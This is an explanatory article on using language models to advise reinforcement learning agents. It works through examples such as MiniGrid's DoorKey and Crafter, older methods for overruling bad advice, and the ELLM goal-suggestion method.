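# Language models as fallible advisors to reinforcement learning agents

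## Reinforcement learning and what it means to advise a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, without being told the right move in each situation. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. This takes a great deal of practice, and what the program learns in one situation may not carry over to another. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) counts both among the method's basic problems. One remedy is outside guidance, which for decades came from people or from rules that people had written. Since about 2022 researchers have also used language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text that can answer questions and write code. The *learner* is the program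 that learns the task, and its *advisor* is whoever or whatever gives it guidance beyond the task's own reward.

### A key, a door and a goal

DoorKey is a small test task from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In its 8×8 version, the outer walls enclose a square six cells on a side, and an inner wall with a locked door divides it into two rooms. The learner starts in the same room as a key. It has to find the key, pick it up, unlock the door and walk to a goal tile in the other room. As *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes, the layout changes from one attempt to the next, so memorising a route does not help.

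The task's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. Drop and done serve no purpose here. An attempt, or *episode*, ends when the learner reaches the goal or runs out of time. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for success and 0 for failure. If the limit is 640 steps, a learner that reaches the goal after 64 steps gets 0.91, and one that reaches it on the last step gets 0.1. The learner gets no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door.

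The standard vocabulary fits this example easily. A *state* is the situation at one moment: where the learner stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open. (In the actual task the learner sees only part of the grid, a complication that does not matter here.) A *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

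r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the goal pay exactly 1 and let γ be 0.9. A goal 20 steps away is then worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, at the start. With γ at 0.99 it is worth 0.83.

The *action value*, or Q-value, is the return the learner can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on. Suppose the learner is facing the key, with 12 actions left on the best route, starting with picking the key up. Picking it up has a value of 0.9¹¹, about 0.31. Turning left first adds two steps, one to turn away and one to turn back, so its value is 0.9¹³, about 0.25. The learner can tell which action is better only from the gap between these values. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a corridor of three free cells to show that discounting produces this gap. With γ at 1, walking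 away from the goal has the same value as walking towards it, because the learner can always get there eventually.

The learner has to estimate these values from experience. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for that step slightly towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the best action in the next state. If all the estimates start at zero, every target before the first success is 0 + 0.9 × 0, so no estimate changes, however many steps the learner takes. When the learner first reaches the goal tile, only the estimate for the last step rises. On later visits, the estimate for the step before it rises too, and value gradually spreads backwards from the goal to the door and then to the key. Other methods adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table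 of estimates, but they also have nothing to learn from until the learner receives some reward.

### Why random exploration fails

To find reward, the learner must *explore*, which means trying actions that do not look best by its current estimates. The simplest method is to take a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Early on, when all estimates are equal, the learner in effect always chooses at random.

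If the shortest solution has 20 actions, a learner that picks evenly among seven possible actions at each step will produce that exact sequence once in 7²⁰ tries, or about 80 million billion. Its chance of reaching the goal in an episode is higher than this, because many longer routes also work and an episode leaves hundreds of steps in which to find one. A fairer estimate breaks the task into stages. Suppose, purely for illustration, that random wandering picks up the key in one episode out of ten, that one in ten of those episodes goes on to open the door, and that one in ten of those reaches the goal. The learner then succeeds once in 1,000 episodes, or about three times in a training run of 3,000. With three more stages of the same difficulty, it would succeed once in a million episodes, and most runs of 3,000 would end without a single success to learn from.

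Results in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) show how abruptly this sets in. Unaided learners trained for 3,000 episodes, and their success rate was averaged over the last 100 episodes and over ten seeds, which are repetitions of the training with different random numbers. The learners succeeded 99.8% of the time on the 5×5 version of DoorKey but only 2.3% of the time on the 8×8 version, where half as much training again raised the rate only to 4.7%. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, a popular aid that requires no knowledge of the task, did not help either, giving 0.9% success on the 8×8 grid at the best of three settings. A reward written by hand using a few facts about keys and doors raised success there to 100%, a far larger gain than extra training gave.

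### The forms that advice can take

*Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes Najar and Chetouani's definition of advice as any teaching signal that a teacher can send without carrying out the task. Their survey, *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), distinguishes four points at which advice can enter a learner: the reward function, the value estimates, the policy, and the choice of a single action. A language model can supply advice at all four.

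| Form of advice | Example in DoorKey | What it touches | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Pick up the key" | What the learner practises, often through a bonus for reaching the goal | Waste time; change what the learner is learning if the bonus stays in place |
| Reward function | Code that pays 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the door | The reward | Change what the learner is learning |
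| Score for a state | A high score for any state with the key in hand | The value estimates, or the reward if the score is paid out | Waste time, or change what the learner is learning, depending on how the score enters |
| Plan | Key, then door, then goal | The policy, by fixing which subtask comes next | Waste time; hide a good option if the plan is binding |
| Action | "Toggle now", or "never toggle" | The decision | Waste time if it is a suggestion; hide a good option if it is a ban |

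Wasted time is the mildest harm. If an advisor proposes visiting every corner of the first room, the visits are useless, but they don't change the task reward, and the learner can recover if it stops making them. Training budgets are finite, however, and a learner that uses up its budget on 3,000 episodes of visiting corners fails at the task just as it would if the advice had made the task impossible to learn.

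Mistakes in a reward function are worse because more training does not correct them. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes a sensible DoorKey reward that gives 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 1 for the goal, with a further 0.01 for each step towards the current target and a matching penalty for each step away. A small mistake can make such a reward work against its purpose. One reward function in the experiments of Wang and colleagues gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the learner walked in circles, collecting that reward and reaching the goal in only about 5% of episodes. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 at every step is worth up to 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, while the goal gives at most 1. The learner was therefore doing well by the reward it had been given, and more training would only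 have reinforced the circling. Murphy gives a similar example from simulated soccer, in which a player rewarded for touching the ball may touch it repeatedly and neglect the match.

A score for a state can do the same damage if the learner receives it as reward at every step. Murphy describes a safer form of reward shaping (adding extra reward to speed up learning), in which the learner receives only the discounted change in the score from one state to the next. This provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so a bad score can only slow learning. For example, if the score is high next to the dividing wall because the goal lies just behind it, the learner will linger there until experience corrects the estimate.

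The third harm, hiding a good option, arises when advice removes choices. Suppose an advisor concludes that toggling does nothing useful and the learner deletes the action from its list. The door then never opens, so the learner never collects the data that would show the advice was wrong. A binding plan that leaves out the key has the same effect. Such bans are called action masks, and *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) applies them to a set of tasks that includes DoorKey. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) points out that advice about actions can stop a harmful move before it happens, while a penalty arrives only afterward. For a robot near a staircase, that may well justify the risk of a ban. Where nothing can break, a suggestion is safer than a ban, especially if its weight falls to zero during training, as in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping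 from Arbitrary Advice* (2020).

So the harm depends on both the advice and how the learner uses it. The mistaken belief that the door is unimportant slows learning somewhat if it is given as a safe kind of state score. If it is given as a reward for staying away from the door, the learner learns the wrong task, and if it is given as a ban on toggling, the learner cannot succeed.

### What a language model brings, and why it errs

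A person who writes rules for a learner needs to understand both the task and the notation the learner accepts. Language models reduce the need for both kinds of knowledge. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) observes that designing rewards by hand is tedious and tends to miss subtleties that are easier to put into words, and that models trained on vast amounts of text have learned many of these details. An unaided learner on the 8×8 grid almost never discovers even the simple fact that keys open doors.

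*Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) prefers advice in ordinary language to numerical feedback because it comes more naturally to people and should help the learner apply one piece of advice in many states. For example, "Get the key before you go to the door" applies to every layout of DoorKey, whereas approval of one move in one state applies only to that state.

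A language model can also write code, turning a description of the task into a working reward function that then runs at every step without further calls to the model. This matters because calls are cheap only compared with a human expert's time. A training run of 3,000 episodes with a limit of 640 steps can involve nearly two million decisions, and *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that involving a language model directly in training on complex tasks takes a prohibitive amount of computing time and money. The method of Wang and colleagues needs between one and four calls for each reward function. With so few calls, a researcher can also ask the same question several times and compare the answers, which few human experts would agree to.

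Human advisors are fallible too. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi discuss work on teachers of uneven expertise, where the learner must choose whose feedback to use. A language model's mistakes have somewhat different causes. It usually works from a written description and has never acted in the environment, so it has no experience of what its advice leads to. For example, the description of DoorKey contains no warning that a small reward for walking will lead the agent to walk in circles. The model may also lack facts particular to the task, such as that the layout changes every episode or that walking into a closed door does not open it. And it can misread the interface, the names and numbers its code uses to refer to the environment. Wang and colleagues found reward functions that attached the wrong meaning to an action's number or looked up information the environment did not provide.

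Interface errors depend largely on what the prompt describes. When Wang and colleagues described all seven actions and every available field, their automatic checks found no interface errors in any reward function that went on to training. Other errors remained, to a degree that varied by model. With the full description and a single attempt at the reward function, learners on the 8×8 grid averaged 79.2% success with Claude Haiku 4.5 as advisor, 91.1% with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Haiku's standard deviation across ten seeds was 41.8 points, about what eight near-perfect runs and two complete failures would produce. On KeyCorridor, a related task in which the key lies behind another door, the averages were 52.1% for Haiku, 84.2% for Opus and 62.7% for DeepSeek, which had been nearly perfect on the 8×8 grid.

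Poor advice can also leave a learner worse off than no advice. On the 5×5 grid, unaided learners succeeded 99.8% of the time, but those given reward functions that Haiku wrote from a shorter description succeeded 85.3% of the time on average.

A learner needs a way to use advice that is often right and sometimes badly wrong, with no reliable sign of which. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, researchers developed ways to check, discount and overrule bad advice from people and hand-written rules. The question is whether researchers who now use language models as advisors have rediscovered these methods, ignored them, or found something better.

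## How earlier advice-taking agents coped with bad advice

The idea of a program that takes advice is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to John McCarthy's "advice taker", a hypothetical system from around 1960. In 1981 Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow divided the job into five steps, which Cardiff University's *Automated Advice Taking*, a page of course notes, summarises as follows:

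1. Request: ask for general advice, or find a gap in one's own knowledge and ask how to fill it.
2. Interpret: translate the advice into an internal representation.
3. Operationalise: turn the translation into something the program can act on.
4. Integrate: add it to what the program already knows, without creating contradictions or redundancy.
5. Evaluate: look for errors in the new knowledge, and repeat the steps if necessary.

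In DoorKey, a learner that keeps failing at the locked door might request help and get the answer "fetch the key first". To interpret this, it must internally represent holding the key before reaching the door. It has no "fetch" action, so to operationalise the advice it must connect that representation to turning, walking and picking up. It must then reconcile the advice with its existing estimates and check whether it now opens more doors.

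Good advice can become bad at any of these steps. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) trained a program to translate English sentences into a formal coaching language for simulated soccer. The program translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly and most of the others mostly correctly, so the player could receive a faulty rule even when the coach's advice was sound. Most researchers of the period avoided this problem by writing their advice directly in a formal language, and focused on integration and evaluation.

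### Advice that learning can undo

In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik (1994) let an observer watch a learner and type in a suggestion at any time. The learner estimated its action values with a neural network, and the system compiled the suggestion into extra units in that network. Under one sample rule, which Nandivada (2000) reproduces in a lecture on the work, *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, the learner should move east and then north when an enemy is close by to the west and an obstacle is close by to the north. One unit switches on when both conditions hold and raises the estimated value of moving east. Another registers, one step later, that the learner has started the manoeuvre, and raises the value of moving north.

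From then on the extra units were ordinary parts of the network. If moving east turned out badly, Q-learning would lower the value of that move through the same small corrections it applies to every other estimate. Nandivada describes this as letting Q-learning "wash out" poor advice. The system did not test rules before using them, so it evaluated them only through further learning.

In the experiments, the agent moved about a 7×7 grid, fleeing or eliminating enemies and collecting rewards. Gustafson (2000), in *Paper Review #5*, adds that an episode ended on capture or after 500 steps. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four pieces of advice, and trained for 2,000 more. Agents in the comparison group trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada gives these averages:

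| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 39.1 |
| Eliminate enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 46.2 |

The agents evidently used the content of the advice. Advice about eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number of captures, and agents given advice about being surrounded survived longest. The final reward was about the same whether the advice came after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes.

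But all four pieces of advice were helpful, so these results do not show that learning removes the effects of bad advice. The abstract of the longer version, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), also reports gains for a learner "given good advice" and lists no experiment with bad advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues state that an agent can recover "reasonably quickly" from poor advice, but they cite Maclin's 1995 thesis for this and give no figures. Gustafson cautions that even good advice might not reduce how much experience the learner needs, because the extra units also need training.

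The effect of bad advice is also likely to wash out unevenly, because Q-learning corrects the value of an action only when the learner takes it. If bad advice makes a useless action look attractive, the learner takes it often and soon corrects the error, but it hardly ever takes a necessary action that advice has made look useless. If it explores on 10% of its steps, picking uniformly at random among DoorKey's seven actions, it will try the neglected action about once in 70 visits to the state, and one trial rarely moves an estimate far.

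Kuhlmann and colleagues kept advice separate from what their players learned through experience. The players had to keep a ball away from opponents, and each action value approximated how long the episode would last. An advice unit added 2.0 to an action's value if a rule recommended it and subtracted 2.0 if a rule opposed it. This adjustment never faded, but a player could "unlearn" it by moving its own estimate 2.0 in the opposite direction. The four rules were the researchers' first thoughts after watching the players. One was to hold the ball when no opponent is within eight metres. Over five trials, players with this rule consistently outperformed players without it, but to the researchers' surprise they did not learn faster. The researchers also gave the players all-round vision instead of the simulator's usual 90-degree view, so the rules' conditions were always evaluated accurately,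 which removed one common reason for a sound rule to give bad advice.

### Advice as a soft constraint

A human coach may know that a player close to the goal should shoot without knowing what numerical value to assign to shooting. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, therefore let the coach state a preference. For example, the coach can say that a player should prefer shooting to passing when within 15 metres of the goal and with an angle of at least 25 degrees past the goalkeeper. Formally, this means that under those conditions the value of shooting should exceed the value of passing by at least a chosen margin.

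The word "should" matters here. Other researchers had treated instructions as binding, and Maclin and colleagues point to the learners of Andre and Russell (2001), which assume that their commands are fully correct. In the new method the learner could break a rule at a price. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006), in *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that the learner minimises when it fits its action values:

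model size + C × misfit to data + µ × misfit to advice

Model size is the sum of the absolute weights in the model, and penalizing it discourages needless complexity. Misfit to data is the disagreement between the model's values and those estimated from the learner's experience. Misfit to advice is how far the model falls short of what the rules require. C and µ set how heavily each kind of misfit is penalized.

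A toy case shows how this works. Let v be the value of one action relative to another. The advice requires v to be at least 1, and each of n experiences puts it at −2. Measure misfit by absolute error, ignore model size, and set C = 1 and µ = 10. For any v between −2 and 1, the total cost is

n × (v + 2) + 10 × (1 − v)

Following the advice exactly (v = 1) incurs a penalty of 3n, and following the experience exactly (v = −2) incurs a penalty of 30. With fewer than ten experiences, the first penalty is smaller, so the learner follows the advice exactly. At ten the penalties are equal, and at eleven the best value drops to −2. The tipping point, µ ÷ C, does not depend on how wrong the advice is. If experience had put the value at −200, the learner would still have needed about ten experiences to abandon the advice. In a real model, many situations share the same weights, so the change is less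 abrupt.

The learner also reduces µ over time. Maclin and colleagues started their two advice penalties at 10 and 100 and multiplied them by e^(−game number ÷ 2,500), which leaves 37% of the starting value after 2,500 games and 1% after about 11,500. Torrey and colleagues started theirs at 1 and 100 and halved them every 1,000 episodes.

Fading was essential in the 2005 system, although in the toy case enough experience overrides the advice without it. Maclin and colleagues set C to 100 divided by the number of training examples, so that the learner minimised its average error rather than its total error. The data therefore have a total weight of 100 however many games the learner has played, and the outcome depends on the share of examples that contradict the advice. If that share is one in a hundred, those examples have a combined weight of 1 in the toy case, and advice that starts with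 µ at 100 prevails until µ falls below 1, at around game 11,500. More experience of the same kind would not make this happen sooner.

The choice of weights was rather arbitrary. Maclin and colleagues say that they picked their values of µ without trying others. Torrey and colleagues started C at 1,000 and did not divide it by the number of examples, while their largest µ was 100. With these values, a single contrary experience would have been enough to overturn the advice in the toy case.

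Maclin and colleagues tested the method on BreakAway, a soccer task in which two attackers try to score against a goalkeeper within ten seconds. Attackers who choose actions at random score in fewer than 3% of games. After 25,000 games, averaged over ten runs, learners with preference advice earned significantly more reward than learners without advice, and also more than learners with the older kind of advice about values. As in the 1994 experiments, the learners received only sensible rules.

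Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009) came closer to testing imperfect advice in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, because they took their rules from what a learner had discovered in another game. A player trained to keep possession learns when a pass is safe, but in BreakAway a pass must also bring the ball nearer the goal, so the old rule is partly wrong in the new task. They report that such rules can still speed up learning substantially. A person had to specify which players and objects in one game corresponded to which in the other, and could add advice about the differences.

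### Repairing a wrong plan

The clearest evidence that bad advice does harm comes from plans. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) studies a maze in which a learner collects flags and carries them to an exit, earning a reward of 100 for each flag. A planning program first produces a list of stages, such as entering a room and taking its flag. Each state gets a score according to the stage it has reached, and potential-based shaping, the safe form of reward shaping, rewards the learner for changes in that score. The paper cites an earlier finding by Grześ and Kudenko (2008) that a flawed plan lowers performance and is sometimes worse than no plan.

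One of their examples shows why. The maze contains flag A, but the plan also lists a flag C that does not exist. The plan tells the learner to enter room C, take flag C, walk back and then fetch flag A. Every later stage requires the learner to be holding flag C. The learner's score rises as it approaches room C and can never rise further. When it leaves the room without the flag, it drops back to an earlier stage and loses the extra reward it had gained. The shaping therefore pulls the learner towards an empty room and does not help it fetch flag A.

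The best policy still ignores flag C, but the learner is not guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time. In experiments with one, two or three non-existent flags, each repeated ten times, learners that kept the faulty plan performed below the best level throughout the 50,000 episodes.

The repair method keeps a confidence value for each flag in the plan, which is the ratio of episodes in which the learner found the flag to episodes in which it did not. If the value falls below 0.3, meaning the learner found the flag in fewer than about a quarter of episodes, it marks the flag for checking. The next time it enters the room where the flag should be, it stops learning and systematically tries every available action in every square. If it finds the flag, it resets the confidence value and resumes learning. Otherwise, it deletes the flag from its knowledge, and the planner produces a new plan.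 The learner begins these checks only after a few hundred episodes, so that ordinary exploration has time to find the flags.

Learners with the repair method performed poorly for a few hundred episodes and then matched learners that had the correct plan from the start. The results were similar with up to eight non-existent flags. Every action and every jump during a search counted as a time step.

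However, the method only repairs plans that contain something non-existent, and Efthymiadis and colleagues leave missing steps and wrong ordering to future work. The search needs a simulator that can return the learner to an earlier position, and trying each action once is enough only where actions always have the same result. The experiments measure how much the repair improved on the faulty plan, but not how the faulty plan compared with no advice, because they didn't include a learner without a plan.

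### A guarantee that survives misleading advice

Toro Icarte and colleagues used advice only to decide what the learner should explore first. Their learner builds a model of its world by recording where each action leads and what reward it brings. It is a variant of R-MAX, an algorithm that assigns the largest possible reward to any action it has not yet tried enough times, and so keeps heading for the nearest such action.

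The advice comes as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what should happen over time, such as "eventually reach the key, and after that eventually reach the door" or "never stand on a nail". A program converts the formula into a small diagram that tracks how much of the advice the learner has carried out. To judge how to carry out the next part, the learner uses a rough distance estimate that counts squares and ignores walls. It first tries the unexplored actions that seem closest to advancing the advice, and it tries those that would break the advice only when no other unexplored actions remain.

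The last rule preserves the guarantee. In a world where actions always have the same result, the learner eventually tries every action it can reach, whatever the advice. Its model is then exact, and it calculates the best policy from the model alone. Bad advice can change only the order in which the learner finds things out. In an earlier paper, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues also claimed convergence to a near-optimal policy in worlds with chance outcomes. Their 2018 theorem covers only deterministic worlds, and they say that worlds with chance outcomes need further investigation.

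They tested the guarantee with bad advice. On a 25×50 grid, the reward was −1 for each step, −10 for stepping on a nail and 1,000 for reaching the door with the key. The misleading advice was to visit every nail. Over 20 trials, the typical learner quickly found a policy that followed this advice, then slowly moved to the best one. Surprisingly, learners with the correct advice to get the key and go to the door also took longer to reach the best policy than learners without advice. They did well earlier, but their detours towards promising places delayed the full exploration needed to find the best policy.

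On a harder set of ten random maps, true but incomplete advice was about as useless as none. Each map had four rooms in a row, with keys, nails and fatal holes. Without advice, no learner reached the last door in 50,000 training steps. Advice to fetch each key and go to a door did not help either, because the learners always fell into a hole on the way. They did best when the advice also warned them about nails and holes. The convergence guarantee was of little use to a learner that had only 50,000 steps. Because it depends on trying everything, the guarantee also suits a simulator far better than a robot, which a single fall may destroy.

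### What the old tests left out

All these results come from small mazes, grids and soccer exercises with a few players. The researchers mostly wrote the advice themselves, in a form chosen to suit the learner, and the learner usually had a single advisor. When they tested wrong advice, they deliberately added errors of a known kind. Advice about a flag that doesn't exist, for example, causes the same failure every episode, which makes the error easy to detect.

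Advice that works moderately well is harder to reject than advice that is plainly bad. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) continues the older line of work with a learner that chooses between following advice and learning unaided. In a 20×20 grid, the learner received good advice, adversarial advice that recommended the exact opposite, or "friendly" advice that led to an easier but inferior goal. The proposed methods quickly learned to ignore the adversarial advice. A simpler method, which mostly picked whichever option had earned the most reward so far, settled for the inferior goal when given friendly advice because it ignored how much the unaided learner was still improving. Language models write fluent and plausible advice, so the friendly case is probably more relevant to them.

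With those limits in mind, the older work supports six lessons.

1. Check advice before using it. Efthymiadis and colleagues began checking only after hundreds of episodes, and the learner performed poorly in the meantime. A search of one room at the start could have saved most of that time.
2. Let experience overrule advice. This requires the learner to keep trying the actions that the advice discourages, or it will never collect the evidence against it.
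3. Fade the advice. Where contrary evidence is rare, advice with a fixed weight can prevail indefinitely.
4. Prefer forms of advice that cannot change the goal, such as potential-based shaping or an order of exploration. They protect the best policy, but not the time it takes to find it.
5. Ask selectively. Torrey and Taylor, in *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), found that the same amount of advice can have different effects depending on when the learner receives it, and the method in *Policy Shaping* (2013) is robust to human feedback that is infrequent and inconsistent.
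6. Run bad-advice tests. They should include plausible, mediocre advice as well as obvious sabotage, and a learner with no advice for comparison.

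## Asking a language model for goals to explore

A goal leaves the learner more freedom than any other form of advice. "Chop tree" doesn't tell the learner how to get to the tree, and if chopping trees turns out to be useless, the learner has lost little besides practice time. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method based on this idea, called ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models). An ELLM learner begins with a practice phase in which its only rewards are for reaching goals that a language model suggests.

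### From a sentence to a reward

The main tests took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights off monsters, and the game keeps a list of 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. At each step ELLM works as follows:

1. A program reads the visible objects, the inventory and the player's health from the simulator and puts them into a short English description.
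2. A language model (OpenAI's Codex) receives this description, a list of permitted verbs and two sample answers, and replies with several goals, such as "chop tree" or "attack cow".
3. ELLM drops any goal that the learner has already achieved in the current episode.
4. The learner acts, and another program describes what it just did.
5. If this description is close enough in meaning to one of the goals, the learner receives a reward.

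To measure closeness, a smaller language model turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings point in similar directions. If c is the vector for what the learner did and g is the vector for a goal, then

similarity = (c · g) ÷ (|c| × |g|)

The reward equals the similarity if the similarity exceeds a threshold T, and is 0 otherwise. If the list has several goals, only the highest similarity counts.

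Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Let "chop tree" be (3, 4), "drink water" (4, −3) and "chop grass" (4, 3), each of length 5, and let the threshold T be 0.9. The model suggests chopping a tree and drinking water, and the learner chops a tree. The similarity to "chop tree" is (9 + 16) ÷ 25 = 1, and the similarity to "drink water" is (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0, so the reward is 1. ELLM now drops "chop tree" for the rest of the episode. Suppose the next list contains "chop grass" and the learner chops another tree. The similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, which is above T, so the learner gets a reward of 0.96 for chopping grass, though it hasn't chopped any. A higher threshold would prevent this but would also reject correct descriptions that use different words.

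During practice, ELLM learners unlocked about 6 achievements per episode, averaged over five seeds. Learners that only sought novelty stayed below 3, while learners with perfect goals, which earned reward for all sensible goals and no others, reached about 9. Common sense can help a lot in this comparison because Du and colleagues had replaced Crafter's all-purpose "do" action with specific verb-noun pairs, producing 260 actions, many of them absurd, such as drinking a skeleton.

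After practice, a new learner trained on each of seven tasks, with actions from the practised policy replacing half of its random exploratory actions. The suggested goals therefore affected how the new learner explored but not its objective, much as in the work of Toro Icarte and colleagues. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks. Continuing to train the practised policy on the new task worked badly in Crafter, where learners often lost skills they already had.

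### What the learner was rewarded for

Du and colleagues also sorted the goals by quality, once for everything the model suggested and once for everything that earned a reward.

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Out of context | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in Crafter | Make path | 5.0% | 0% |
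| Against common sense | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |

Crafter removed nearly all the impossible or out-of-context goals, since a learner can't drink water where there is none. It didn't remove pointless goals, and their share doubled. Removing the other two kinds would by itself raise that share to about 20%. The rest of the rise probably comes from how ELLM judged success. It counted an action if the learner attempted it in front of the right object, so "mine grass" took a single action on any patch of grass, while attacking a skeleton required finding one first.

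About a third of the rewards were thus for pointless goals, but the learners still did at least twice as well as the novelty-seekers. A second prompt, with fewer sample goals and longer instructions, made the advice much worse. Sensible goals fell to 34.1% of suggestions and pointless ones rose to 54.8% of rewards, but performance during practice did not fall much.

The rule in step 3 may explain why. A pointless goal can earn a reward only once per episode, so the learner gains nothing by continuing to mine grass. When Du and colleagues removed the rule, learners repeated a small set of easy goals and stopped exploring widely. The DoorKey learner that walked in circles for 0.02 a step was likewise exploiting a small reward that it could collect without limit.

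The researchers also supplied some of the good sense, since six of the ten sensible goals that earned rewards appeared among the sample answers in their original prompt. The result with the second prompt, which contained only two sample goals, suggests that the method does not depend on this help.

### The goal that never came up

These filters can only remove goals from the model's list, not add missing ones. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which a player needs to mine stone. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent the learner from acquiring a key skill.

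Omissions are also harder to notice than bad suggestions. Repeated failures exposed the non-existent flags of Efthymiadis and colleagues, but a goal that nobody suggests produces no failures or rewards, so the learner has no record of it.

Asking a model about every candidate makes its omissions countable. Du and colleagues did this in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot has to put five misplaced objects where people would put them. They listed every pairing of an object with a place and asked a GPT-3 model whether the object belonged there. Over four rooms, the model rejected between 87.6% and 94.0% of the wrong placements. It accepted 85.7% and 87.5% of the correct ones in the first two rooms, but 50% and 66.7% in the other two. ELLM learners beat the novelty-seekers during practice in three of the four rooms, and their success was much higher in the first two, where the model had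 missed the least. Four rooms are too few to prove much, and some of the model's "errors" were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living room table.

The figures suggest that a missing goal does more harm than an unnecessary one. Suppose a room has 100 possible pairings, 8 of them correct. With the accuracies from the second room, the model would approve 7 correct placements and about 9 wrong ones. More than half of the approved placements would be wrong, but they would include nearly all the goals the learner needs.

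An omission can also occur when the model suggests the right goal but the program in step 4 fails to recognise that the learner has reached it. Du and colleagues tested this by replacing their exact descriptions with those of a program trained on 847 human and 900 synthetic captions, and lowering T to 0.5. This version missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed "chop grass" every time, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) rather than the action. It also gave many false rewards, especially for goals that shared a word with the true one. As in the hand-worked example, learners that chopped a tree often got credit for chopping grass. Performance dropped but remained fairly good over three seeds.

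For the missing pickaxe, Du and colleagues proposed four remedies, which they did not test:

- add a reward for novelty;
- tell the model what the learner has achieved so far, or how the environment responds;
- put facts about the game into the prompt;
- train the model further on data from the task.

If the language model had never learned about pickaxes, only the novelty reward would help. That reward follows the older lesson that a learner must keep trying things its advisor does not recommend.

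Later work gives some support to putting facts into the prompt. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave a newer model, DeepSeek-R1, an account of the game and asked it for a program that picks goals, ranks them by priority and includes a tree of tools. On Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, their learners collected a diamond, which requires a long chain of tools, after about 3.7 million steps. In a rerun of ELLM with DeepSeek-V3, learners had not collected one after 5 million steps. The two methods differ in too many ways to credit the prompt alone.

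In the rerun, ELLM's score, an average over the success rates for all 22 achievements, was 28.4, against 24.8 for a learner with no advice and 33.8 for the new method. The unaided learner could learn from the game's own rewards, unlike the novelty-seekers of 2023. Its score varied by 5.7 points either way, so ELLM's lead over it is not clear. Although ELLM consulted the model only every 200 steps, it ran at about 90 steps per second, while the unaided learner ran at more than 13,000.

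Qi and colleagues' learners also ruled out actions that the language model classed as irrelevant to the current goals. A strict ban helped early on, but after 10 million steps learners with the ban scored 38.5, compared with 40.0 for learners without one. Like other advice, the ban worked best when it faded. Learners scored highest, at 43.9, when the ban tightened until 40% of the way through training and was gone by 80%.

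### Filtering goals by the learner's progress

Practising a sensible goal still wastes time if the learner has already mastered it or cannot reach it yet. A common remedy, older than language models, is to practise the goals on which the learner's success rate is changing. This excludes both mastered and impossible goals, because the success rate on them stays the same.

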